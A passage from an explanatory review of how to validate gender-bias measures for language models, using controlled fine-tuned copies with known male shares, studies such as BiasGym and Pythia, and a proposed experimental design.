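A measure of stereotype may even be faulty if it follows the male share. Van der Wal explains that a measure needs divergent validity, meaning it should not correlate strongly with things it isn't supposed to measure. One example is grammatical gender, such as the feminine gender of the German word for nurse, "Krankenschwester". If a measure of gender bias correlates with grammatical gender, researchers who consider the two separate would see this as a fault, but those who count grammatical gender as part of the bias would not.

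The same reasoning applies to skew. Van der Wal suggests that gender bias may have at least two parts, stereotype and a "male-as-norm" bias, which is the assumption that people are male unless there is a sign that they aren't. A high prior probability for male pronouns could be a symptom of the latter. What a sound measure should do therefore depends on its target:

| Target of the measure | Copies that differ only in skew | Copies that differ only in stereotype |
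|---|---|---|
| Skew | Scores change | Scores stay the same |
| Stereotype | Scores stay the same | Scores change |
| Both | Scores change | Scores change |

The published ranking has two opposite interpretations, depending on what a measure should detect. AULA is the best of the five if the target is skew, but its correlation may be a sign of contamination if the target is only stereotype. Testing the measures on both kinds of series would help decide between these interpretations.

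Kaneko and colleagues answer this objection by noting that researchers disagree about how to define social bias, and that experimenters can choose the fine-tuning to suit their definition. This is a good defence of the general method, and other experiments have planted bias by occupation, by stereotyped sentence and by task label. But it doesn't justify a ranking that depends on the male share alone. It also means the experimenter has to define the bias before building the models, and different definitions may favour different measures.

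"Stereotype" is a broad term. To find out why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs give such different results, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used the same formula to score 19 masked language models on the gender items of both. The models were four versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus 15 debiased copies. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325.

They then removed or rewrote flawed items, so that the two sentences in every pair differed only in gender. This raised the correlation to 0.447. Next, they sorted the remaining items into four categories taken from social psychology:

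| Category | Share of StereoSet | Share of CrowS-Pairs | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 22.9% | 7.0% | 0.787 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 43.5% | 34.8% | 0.477 |
| Roles and behaviours | 22.0% | 53.5% | 0.303 |
| Physical characteristics | 11.7% | 4.7% | 0.511 |

When they gave each category the same weight, the overall correlation rose to 0.667. They conclude that the two tests disagreed partly because they covered different kinds of stereotype.

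This explanation is plausible, but the figures are uncertain. Only 187 CrowS-Pairs items remain after the editing, including about 13 on personality traits and 9 on physical characteristics. After the reweighting, those 9 items determine a quarter of the score. Most of the models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

The categories also matter when choosing which stereotype to plant. Occupational stereotypes belong to roles and behaviours, the category where the two tests agreed least and the only one where their correlation was not statistically significant. A measure that correctly ranks models by occupational stereotypes may therefore be poor at detecting the belief that women are emotional.

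### Bias learned early and bias added late

A language model learns about gender from scratch during its original training. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed this process in a small LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time. They trained it on about 90 million words from Wikipedia, saved copies along the way, and looked for the entry in the word vectors that best separated male from female words.

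During roughly the first third of the first pass through the text, the best vector entry kept changing. The model then settled on one entry, which the researchers call the gender unit, and its vectors gradually reorganised around it. After about three passes, the model mainly strengthened distinctions it had already learned. The gender unit alone could then classify words as male or female with about 90% accuracy. It mostly separated female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the vector.

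Biases about occupations developed at different speeds. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the training text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. The researchers suspect that such differences in the text explain the delay.

Controlled fine-tuning starts after pretraining, when BERT already represents gender and occupations. Additional sentences about men may therefore mostly raise the probability of "he" and leave the older associations in place. A measure could detect this late change and still miss a bias that developed along with the word vectors. However, an LSTM is very different from BERT, so bias may not develop in the same stages in both.

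Fine-tuning can also leave traces that broader training might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 text-generating models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as learning false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the average difference between their internal activations over the first few tokens. For a model trained on baking, this difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

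The researchers suspect that the models overfit to a concept that all the training examples share. When they removed the difference, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text and better at predicting unrelated text. They warn that such models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training.

The sentences in the gendered corpora also share a concept, since each contains a gender word. A trace that all the copies share does not change their order. But the sentences have more in common at *r* = 1, where they all contain male words, than at *r* = 0.5, so the traces may be strongest at the ends of the series. A measure could then respond to this overfitting instead of to anything an ordinary male-leaning model would have.

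Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data is a possible remedy. In the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, it removed most of the traces but sometimes made the models worse at learning the intended material. An experimenter could add the same ordinary sentences without gender words to every mixture, which would leave the male share unchanged. The problem may also be smaller for gendered corpora, because 2 million news sentences cover many more subjects than documents about cakes.

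Models can also acquire bias late in training outside controlled experiments. Steed and colleagues remeasured RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and occupations after fine-tuning it on biographies. The fine-tuning data explained almost all of the apparent influence of the original model's associations. Controlled fine-tuning may therefore be fairly realistic for models adapted to a task, but less so for models that have only been pretrained. Experiments that repeat part of pretraining, such as those in *Pythia*, are more realistic for pretrained models.

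### Whether the ranking applies to other models

Controlled models differ from one another much more than ordinary models do. They range from copies that nearly always predict "she" to copies that nearly always predict "he", while the original BERT and ALBERT score 0.63 and 0.74 on the pronoun check. Van der Wal notes that a measure may be good at telling high bias from extremely high bias but poor at telling medium from high.

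Even a measure that is equally good everywhere would have a lower correlation among ordinary models. Assume that its scores rise in a straight line with the male share and that the noise is constant. If *c* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the spread of the ordinary models as a fraction of the full spread, their correlation would be:

*c*′ = *uc* ÷ √(1 − *c*² + *u*²*c*²)

If ordinary models are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, then *u* is 0.2. AULA's best correlation, 0.60, would fall to 0.15. To reach 0.60 among these models, a measure would need a correlation of about 0.97 over the full range.

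Some evidence nevertheless suggests that rankings from controlled models apply elsewhere. Bommasani and Liang measured the gender bias of 104 professions in word vectors derived from texts of each decade of the twentieth century and from more recent texts. They compared the results with US employment statistics on the proportions of men and women in those professions. Their own measure, which uses averages of word vectors, correlated significantly with the statistics in every case. Measures that use a first principal component often did not, and MAC correlated negatively or not at all.

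Schröder and colleagues had found a similar order in their fine-tuned BERT models, with WEAT and SAME ahead of Direct Bias and MAC. One test used planted bias and the other used historical records, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two similar tests would be. MAC's result is less surprising because a sum of similarities to male and female words can't represent a difference between genders, as Bommasani and Liang point out.

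Debiased models are a harder case, and an important one, because researchers use bias measures to compare debiasing methods. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, applied several methods to the large versions of BERT and ALBERT. Context-debias retrains a model so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" become perpendicular to those of gender words. Sent-debias leaves the model itself unchanged and removes a gender direction from its output vectors. They scored the results with SEAT, which uses vectors, and with the template-based score. For BERT, the two measures contradicted each other:

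| Debiasing method | SEAT | Template-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Context-debias | Much less bias | More bias |
| Sent-debias | More bias | Much less bias |

Tokpo and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise gender from the vectors of words such as "she" and "man", and applied it to stereotyped words such as "cheerleader" and "warrior". The debiased models still contained a significant amount of gender information. The researchers conclude that each debiasing method can hide bias from some measures but not all, and that each measure can miss bias hidden by some methods. The conclusion is based on only two established measures, but these are enough to show that a measure can miss bias that remains in a model.

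A bias measure could perfectly rank copies of a model fine-tuned on known proportions of gendered text and still give misleading scores for debiased models. The fine-tuning changes a model's predictions, while a debiasing method may change exactly the part of the model that the measure uses. An experimenter could test for this by debiasing every copy in a series and scoring them all again.

### Links between intrinsic scores and harm in use

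The last step is to infer harm in an application from an accurate intrinsic score. Steed and colleagues tested this step by changing the bias of RoBERTa before training it for a task. They used an expanded version of the template-based score as their intrinsic measure. For their extrinsic measure, they used the usual BiasInBios comparison but divided the recognition rate for women by the rate for men instead of taking the difference.

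Before any changes, the language model's intrinsic bias score and the classifier's disparities had a correlation of 0.43 across 28 occupations. This correlation does not by itself show that bias passes from the language model to the application. When the researchers trained the same classifier from random starting values, with no pretraining, its disparities had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the normal classifier. Reducing the intrinsic score with Sent-debias also had little effect on the disparities, and the classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

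The biographies explained most of the disparities. In a statistical model that included both factors, a 10% increase in the proportion of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Lowering the language model's association between an occupation and "she" by 0.3 on a logarithmic scale went with an increase of only 0.5%, whereas a transfer of bias would predict a decrease. The initial correlation of 0.43 probably arose because the original training text and the biographies contain similar stereotypes.

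The language model mattered more in a second task, recognising toxic comments. When RoBERTa associated much more negative sentiment with a group, there were 3.7% more false alarms about comments mentioning that group. The task data still had the larger effect, since a 10% increase in the proportion of toxic mentions went with 6.3% more false alarms.

Tokpo and colleagues argue that the template-based score is unsuitable for judging Sent-debias, because Sent-debias alters the vectors of the gender words and so produces low scores almost automatically. Intrinsic bias in the Sent-debias experiment may therefore have fallen less than it seemed. The objection doesn't apply to the classifiers trained from random starting values. In their own experiments, too, no intrinsic debiasing method used alone had a consistent effect on extrinsic bias.

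Other studies have found stronger links, but these often depend on the setting. The correlation in *Choose Your Lenses*, for example, disappeared when the dataset changed. The paper's intrinsic measure was how easily a classifier could extract gender from a model's internal vectors. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations after fine-tuning and stronger ones when a model gets its task through a prompt or summarises text.

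The choice of measures may explain some of the weak results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that using different metrics for intrinsic and extrinsic bias makes it impossible to tell whether the biases are unrelated or the metrics are incompatible. Using the same kind of metric for both, it reports that bias can transfer from a pretrained model to its applications. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

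A weak link between an intrinsic measure and bias in an application doesn't prove that the measure is wrong. The measure may describe the language model accurately, while the application's training data overwrites the bias. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train every copy in a controlled series on the same biographies and check whether the gap between male and female surgeons follows the original male share. If the gap is the same for all the copies, the planted bias did not transfer, and even a perfect intrinsic measure could not have predicted the gap. If the gap follows the male share but the intrinsic score doesn't, the measure failed to detect a bias that did transfer.

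### Which kinds of validity controlled models can test

Social scientists have long had to measure things without a known true value, and they judge a measure by several kinds of evidence. Bommasani and Liang apply eight criteria from social science to bias measures. The first six in the table concern validity, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and the other two concern reliability, or whether its results are stable. The last column describes what controlled models could add.

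| Criterion | What it requires | What controlled models can test |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The measure passes basic sanity checks | Whether an all-male copy and an all-female copy get clearly different scores |
| Content validity | The measure reflects the theory of what bias is | Only indirectly, when a faulty formula misses the planted bias |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with credible measures of the same thing | Agreement with the planted bias, if this can replace a credible measure |
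| Predictive validity | It predicts credible measures of related things | Nothing, unless every copy also goes through an application |
| Hypothesis validity | It helps to answer scientific questions | Some questions, such as whether training amplifies a bias |
| Consequential validity | Its use has desirable effects on society | Nothing |
| Agreement between annotators | Different annotators produce similar results | Nothing |
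| Sensitivity | Results are stable when settings change | Whether new word lists or formulas change the order of the copies |

Controlled models are most useful for testing convergent validity. Bommasani and Liang could not test it in the usual way, by comparing their measure with an established one, because no earlier measure was trusted enough. They instead compared their automatic measure for texts with human judgements about eight professions. A planted proportion provides another standard for comparison, but only for the kind of bias the experimenter planted.

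Van der Wal includes a similar test in guidelines for designing bias measures. The test is whether researchers can train models that differ systematically in bias, and whether the measure separates them in the expected direction and by the expected amount. The series based on the male share mainly test direction. Testing the amount would require knowing how much more biased a copy at a male share of 0.9 is than one at 0.7, which is difficult because the copies respond unevenly to the text.

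Amplification is easier to measure in controlled models because the experimenter knows the proportions in the text. For example, the copies near the ends of the male-share series amplified the skew of their text, and a researcher could check whether a bias measure detects this.

Van der Wal also describes intervention validity, a special case of convergent validity. A researcher changes the part of a model that a measure identifies as biased and checks whether biased behaviour decreases. Van der Wal and colleagues found that debiasing the LSTM's word vectors could reduce bias in a sentence-similarity test. That test used the model's own vectors without further training, which may explain why the intervention worked better than those of Steed and colleagues. In controlled fine-tuning, the researcher instead adds a bias and checks whether the measure's score increases. A measure that passed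 both checks would have much stronger support than one that passed only one.

A bias measure's reliability is difficult to assess with ordinary models. According to van der Wal, CrowS-Pairs scores vary considerably between Pythia models that differ only in their random seeds. Either the measure is unreliable or the models learned different amounts of bias. Repeated runs of a controlled series could help distinguish these explanations, because the pronoun check would show how much the runs differ in skew. A measure of skew would be unreliable if its scores changed a lot between runs while the pronoun probabilities barely changed. Testing a measure of stereotype would require a similar check on individual occupations.

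## Controlled versions of text-generating models

Chatbots and writing assistants use models that produce text by predicting each word from the words before it. An experimenter can plant a bias in such a model much as in BERT. Measuring the bias is harder because the scores need different formulas, and training a model to follow instructions can make what it writes differ from what it has learned.

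### Scores without a masked slot

A left-to-right model can't use the occupation in "____ is a nurse" to choose the pronoun, because the pronoun comes first. One solution is to put the occupation first and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word after "The nurse said that". *LFTF* (2025) bases its bias score on such next-word probabilities, using prompts about 262 professions.

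Another solution is to compare whole sentences. Multiplying the next-word probabilities gives a true probability for the sentence, so there is no need for the pseudo-log-likelihood used with masked models:

log P(*S*) = Σ log P(*w* | the words before *w*)

This score mixes skew and stereotype. Suppose a model begins a sentence with "He" with probability 0.06 and with "She" with probability 0.03. The probability of "nurse" is 0.001 after "He is a" and 0.004 after "She is a". If the other words are equally likely in both sentences, "She is a nurse" is twice as probable as "He is a nurse". Now suppose fine-tuning changes only the probabilities of the opening pronouns, to 0.081 for "He" and 0.009 for "She". "He is a nurse" becomes 2.25 times as probable as "She is a nurse", even though the model associates women with nursing as strongly as before.

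Dividing a model's loss on a sentence by the sentence's length can hide gender bias. (The loss is low when the model assigns the sentence a high probability.) In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) convert this length-adjusted loss on male and female versions of a sentence into a male and a female share for each profession. They conclude that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has no bias relative to equal shares. Its score corresponds to shares within about three percentage points of 50% for a typical profession. But in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had the same model continue sentences about electricians, and at least 90% of its continuations were about men.

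The formula may explain the difference. Standard software averages the loss over the tokens in a sentence. If the female version of a six-token sentence is ten times as probable as the male one, averaging reduces this ratio to the sixth root of 10, or 1.47. The female share would then be only 59%.

The training method may also affect pronoun choices. Weller and colleagues trained masked and left-to-right models on the same data and had them choose pronouns in sentences about occupations. The masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, while the left-to-right models leaned slightly more male. Part of this difference could come from the scoring, since the masked models filled a gap and the others compared whole sentences. Still, a male share of 0.7 in the training data may not produce the same lean in both kinds of model.

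### Prompts that look like bias tests

Developers usually train text-generating models further to follow instructions, and this training often discourages stereotyped answers. A model might not answer when asked whether a nurse is more likely to be a man or a woman, but still use "she" for a nurse in a story.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how much the prompt matters in six open models. Their prompts described people by physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts mentioned gender and others didn't, and some gave an instruction while others were plain text to continue. For each pair of prompts, they calculated how much of the probability moved between "he", "she" and "they":

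shift = ½ × (|change in he| + |change in she| + |change in they|)

If the pronoun probabilities go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the shift is 0.4. For most of the models the average shift was about 0.5, so changing the wording moved about half of the probability to other pronouns. Prompts that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The effect was larger when Gao and Kreiss counted the pronouns in generated answers than when they read the probabilities. They also added references to gender to the prompts of two published bias tests, and some of the original results reversed.

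Some of the shift comes from the change in the question rather than from models recognising a test. "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind" can reasonably get a different answer from "What word immediately comes to mind". Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models are aware of being tested, and say that patterns in the training data could explain the results.

Their experiment can't show which kind of prompt measures bias more accurately, but controlled models could. If the male share affected the answers to plain prompts but not to test-like ones, the test-like prompts would be failing to reveal a bias that the experimenter knew was there.

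### BiasGym and biases that can be switched on

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) plant a bias in a model without changing any of its existing weights. They add one token to the vocabulary to represent an invented country, and train this token to make the model associate the country's people with a trait. Most of their experiments cover five traits: always being late, being good at maths, eating spicy food, driving badly and drinking a lot.

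Another language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote 500 short training paragraphs for each trait. The paragraphs vary in topic, medium, style and how openly they express the trait. During training, each paragraph is the answer to a request for a short story about a friend from the invented country. Training changes only the new token's vectors, which start as averages of existing ones. Training takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

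Islam and colleagues checked both the text and the trained token. Three annotators judged a sample of 150 paragraphs and marked 94.5% as biased. After each of the ten passes through the data, the researchers had the model describe people from the invented country and used a program to compare its sentences with a plain statement such as "People from this country are always late". They kept the version of the token that produced the closest match.

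They then used 92 prompts for each trait and had a larger model rate the stereotypes in the answers from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). When two answers got different ratings, people agreed with the larger model about which was more stereotyped 88% of the time. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Real countries | New token | Real countries, prompt against bias | Real countries, prompt and heads removed |
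|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

The new token produces stronger stereotypes than the real countries, which people already associate with the trait. The method is meant to help reduce such stereotypes, as the last column shows. Islam and colleagues use the token to find the attention heads (parts of the model that pass information between words) that contribute most to the biased answer, and switch them off. Much of the reduction comes from the accompanying prompt, which tells the model to avoid stereotypes, but switching off the heads lowers the ratings further in all five models.

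The token failed for some traits, which the averages do not show. In Gemma, it lowered the rating for bad driving from 0.60 to 0.12 and the rating for maths from 0.83 to 0.72. The paper nevertheless describes the token as producing the most stereotyped text for every trait and model. Anyone using such tokens to test a bias measure should check each trait separately.

Islam and colleagues also applied the method to gender, race and religion, using StereoSet. A variant that adds a correcting vector inside the model lowered Mistral's gender score from 69.8 to 50.1 on StereoSet and from 63.0 to 52.3 on CrowS-Pairs. These figures are evidence about removing gender bias, but they don't show how strongly the token had induced it.

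The model shows the planted bias when a prompt contains the new token and otherwise answers as usual. Both conditions use the same weights, so they are better matched than any two fine-tuned copies. But they provide only two levels of bias, and the planted bias is tied to the token, so a measure that uses only "he", "she" and real occupations would give the same score as before.

A graded version seems possible. An experimenter could add eleven tokens for invented occupations to one frozen model and train each token on paragraphs with a different male share, from 0 to 1, so that the model contains the whole series. This design would suit measures that score individual occupations, but it couldn't test measures of overall skew.

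### Encoded and expressed bias

Bouchouchi and colleagues measured bias in a model's internal vectors and in its writing, using the same prompts for both. The prompts combined 14 professions with six neutral descriptions of a person, as in "My friend is a nurse". The model continued each prompt ten times, and another model labelled each continuation as female, male or neutral. The expressed bias of a profession is:

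expressed bias = (female − male) ÷ (female + male + neutral)

They measured encoded bias by how far the internal vector at the end of the prompt pointed along a gender direction. They also scored the professions as a group by how much the individual scores differed from one another, so the group scores reflect stereotype and largely leave out skew.

In Llama, the professions with the most female vectors also tended to get the most female continuations. Diseases, which served as a control, showed almost no such correlation. Bouchouchi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weaker links between intrinsic and extrinsic bias because they used different prompts for each.

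They then fine-tuned three models to reduce gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples from five bias datasets. In Llama, the expressed bias for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. The encoded differences between professions also shrank, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. But those differences remained larger than chance would explain, and the encoded scores still matched the biases the model had expressed before fine-tuning.

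A weakness of the expressed score is that neutral continuations pull it towards zero. With 60 continuations per profession, 10 male and 50 neutral ones give −0.17, and so do 25 female and 35 male ones. In the first case, every electrician whose gender the model mentions is a man. Reporting the share of neutral texts separately from the male share of gendered texts would distinguish these cases.

The expressed bias returned when Bouchouchi and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to describe people as in the 1950s, with the gender roles of the time. This is weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased model trained on historical text could do the same. The results for ordinary writing tasks are more worrying, because fine-tuning brought no improvement in bedtime stories, although it cut the group score from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for English learners.

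To test whether the model uses the encoded information, they also removed the gender direction from the original Llama's internal vectors. This cut the expressed group score for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, which suggests that the model uses this information, although the removal may also have made it less likely to mention gender at all.

These results mean that a single reference value may not be enough for controlled models. Suppose ten copies with different male shares go through the same anti-bias training and all write neutral text afterwards. Their encoded bias might still follow the male share. In that case, a measure based on generated text should give all ten the same score, a measure based on vectors should rank them, and both would be correct. The experimenter can keep the male share as a record of what went into the models, but has to check separately how much bias remains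 in the vectors and how much appears in the generated text. Using the encoded score as the reference would favour measures that rely on a similar gender direction.

### Changing gender neurons

An experimenter can also change gendered output without training the model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for neurons (single units inside the model) that are especially active for feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. It then prompts the model to rewrite sentences in one of these forms while switching off the neurons for the other two.

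The intervention had a small effect on word choice. When Qwen 2.5 rewrote sentences from the larger of two datasets in feminine form, the intervention raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in 600. The largest increase in any test was 0.89 points. But one annotator judged that the intervention raised the share of rewritten sentences with the requested gender from 85% to 99%, and a second judged that it rose from 87% to 94%. One of them also found that rewriting changed a sentence's meaning more often with the intervention than without it.

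Switching off a growing share of these neurons could produce a graded series of versions of one model. So far, though, the method has only helped models follow explicit requests for a gender, not changed the gender they choose by default. The series would also have no training proportion to serve as its known value. Researchers would set the number of silenced neurons, but they would still need to measure the resulting bias.

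### Controlled pretraining

*Pythia* replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training, which is closer to how models normally acquire bias. This also takes much more compute, because the last 7% of training is 21 billion tokens, about 500 times as much text as 2 million sentences of 20 tokens each.

The share of masculine pronouns in the whole training text would be a poor reference value for such a model. If 70% of the pronouns were originally masculine, changing all of those in the last 7% of the text would lower the overall share only to about 65%. Yet this change reversed the largest model's preference for stereotyped pronouns. Text used late in training seems to affect a model much more than its share of the total would suggest.

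Models learn stereotypes early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored more than 780 saved versions of text-generating models for bias. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias scores rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. The *Pythia* result suggests that a bias learned this early can still change near the end of pretraining if the training text changes enough, although the two studies used different models and tests.

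Yahia and colleagues also compared models trained on different mixtures of two large text collections. As the share of one collection rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9. They describe this as a non-monotonic effect of the data, but chance could explain much of it. Elsewhere in the study, ten models that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on the same test, so a comparison with one model per mixture can't reliably detect differences of about a point.

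A graded version of the *Pythia* experiment would be straightforward to design. Researchers could change the masculine pronouns in a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the documents.

### The missing male-share series

A brief search found no study that fine-tunes a current text-generating model on a series of corpora with graded male shares, although one may exist. Several studies come close. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on image captions about women and another on captions about men, which gives the two ends of such a series. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on data with a single level of male bias.

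Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a graded series of datasets of professional biographies. In these, 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the texts were synthetic, written by the model itself, mostly from prompts designed to bring out a bias. Adding synthetic text made the model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. But the percentages measure only how much of the text is synthetic, so they can't serve as a known amount of gender bias. Text that looks harmless can also introduce bias, since synthetic biographies from gender-neutral prompts led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

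Shrestha and Srinivasan set a different target for each profession. They fine-tuned two Llama models towards the actual proportions of men and women in US jobs, and tested them on professions and sentence templates that were not in the training data. The distance from the target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by 54% and 57%.

The shares themselves changed less than this suggests. If 8% of the people in a job are men and the model's male share falls from 50% to 34%, the divergence drops by 54%, but the model has moved less than 40% of the way to the target. An experimenter who planned a male share of 8% would therefore have to measure the share the model actually learned.

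### A possible study

A useful study would vary skew and stereotype separately in one open text-generating model. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, would be a good choice because its saved versions cover every stage of training.

The corpus could be 100,000 news sentences, each mentioning one person, with the occupation before the gender word, as in "The engineer said she would appeal." This order lets a left-to-right model learn which pronoun follows each occupation. A program would change only the gender words. Every training set would also include the same ordinary text without gender words, to limit the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model.

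The table shows the male shares for two groups of occupations, with the same number of sentences about each group. The engineer represents stereotypically male occupations, and the nurse represents stereotypically female ones.

| Step | Skew series: engineer / nurse | Stereotype series: engineer / nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
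| 4 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.1 |

The two series share the mixture with 0.5 for both groups, so there are nine mixtures in total. Ten training runs per mixture would give 90 models, or 50 per series, which is just enough to detect a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% power. Each run should use a different random seed and a different random choice of which sentences become male.

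The researchers would then give a second copy of each model the same instruction training. Yahia and colleagues found that this kind of training mostly preserves existing bias. In OLMo 2, it strengthened the average preference for stereotyped sentences about professions by 14%. A bias introduced by a short fine-tuning run might be less durable, so the researchers would have to check it again after instruction training.

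Each model would need three checks before anyone used it to judge a bias measure:

- **Next-word probabilities.** After new prompts such as "The nurse explained that", the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" should follow the planned shares. Some occupations should be missing from the training text, to show whether the model has learned a general stereotype or only facts about particular words.
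- **Generated stories.** The researchers would count male, female and neutral characters. With 60 stories per occupation, the margin of error for a single male share is about 13 percentage points even if every story mentions a gender, so averages over many occupations are more useful than individual results.
- **Language ability.** The models should predict ordinary text about equally well. Otherwise a bias score might respond to damage from the fine-tuning.

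The measures under test should include sentence comparisons on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a version of the template-based score, a score based on internal vectors, and multiple-choice questions about gender. They should exclude the next-word and story checks to avoid circularity.

The researchers should publish every model's score along with the correlations, and test each prompt-based measure with both plain and test-like wording. They should also train all the copies on one application, such as recognising professions from biographies. The claim that a good score predicts harm in use is the only one of the method's four premises that the two series alone can't test.
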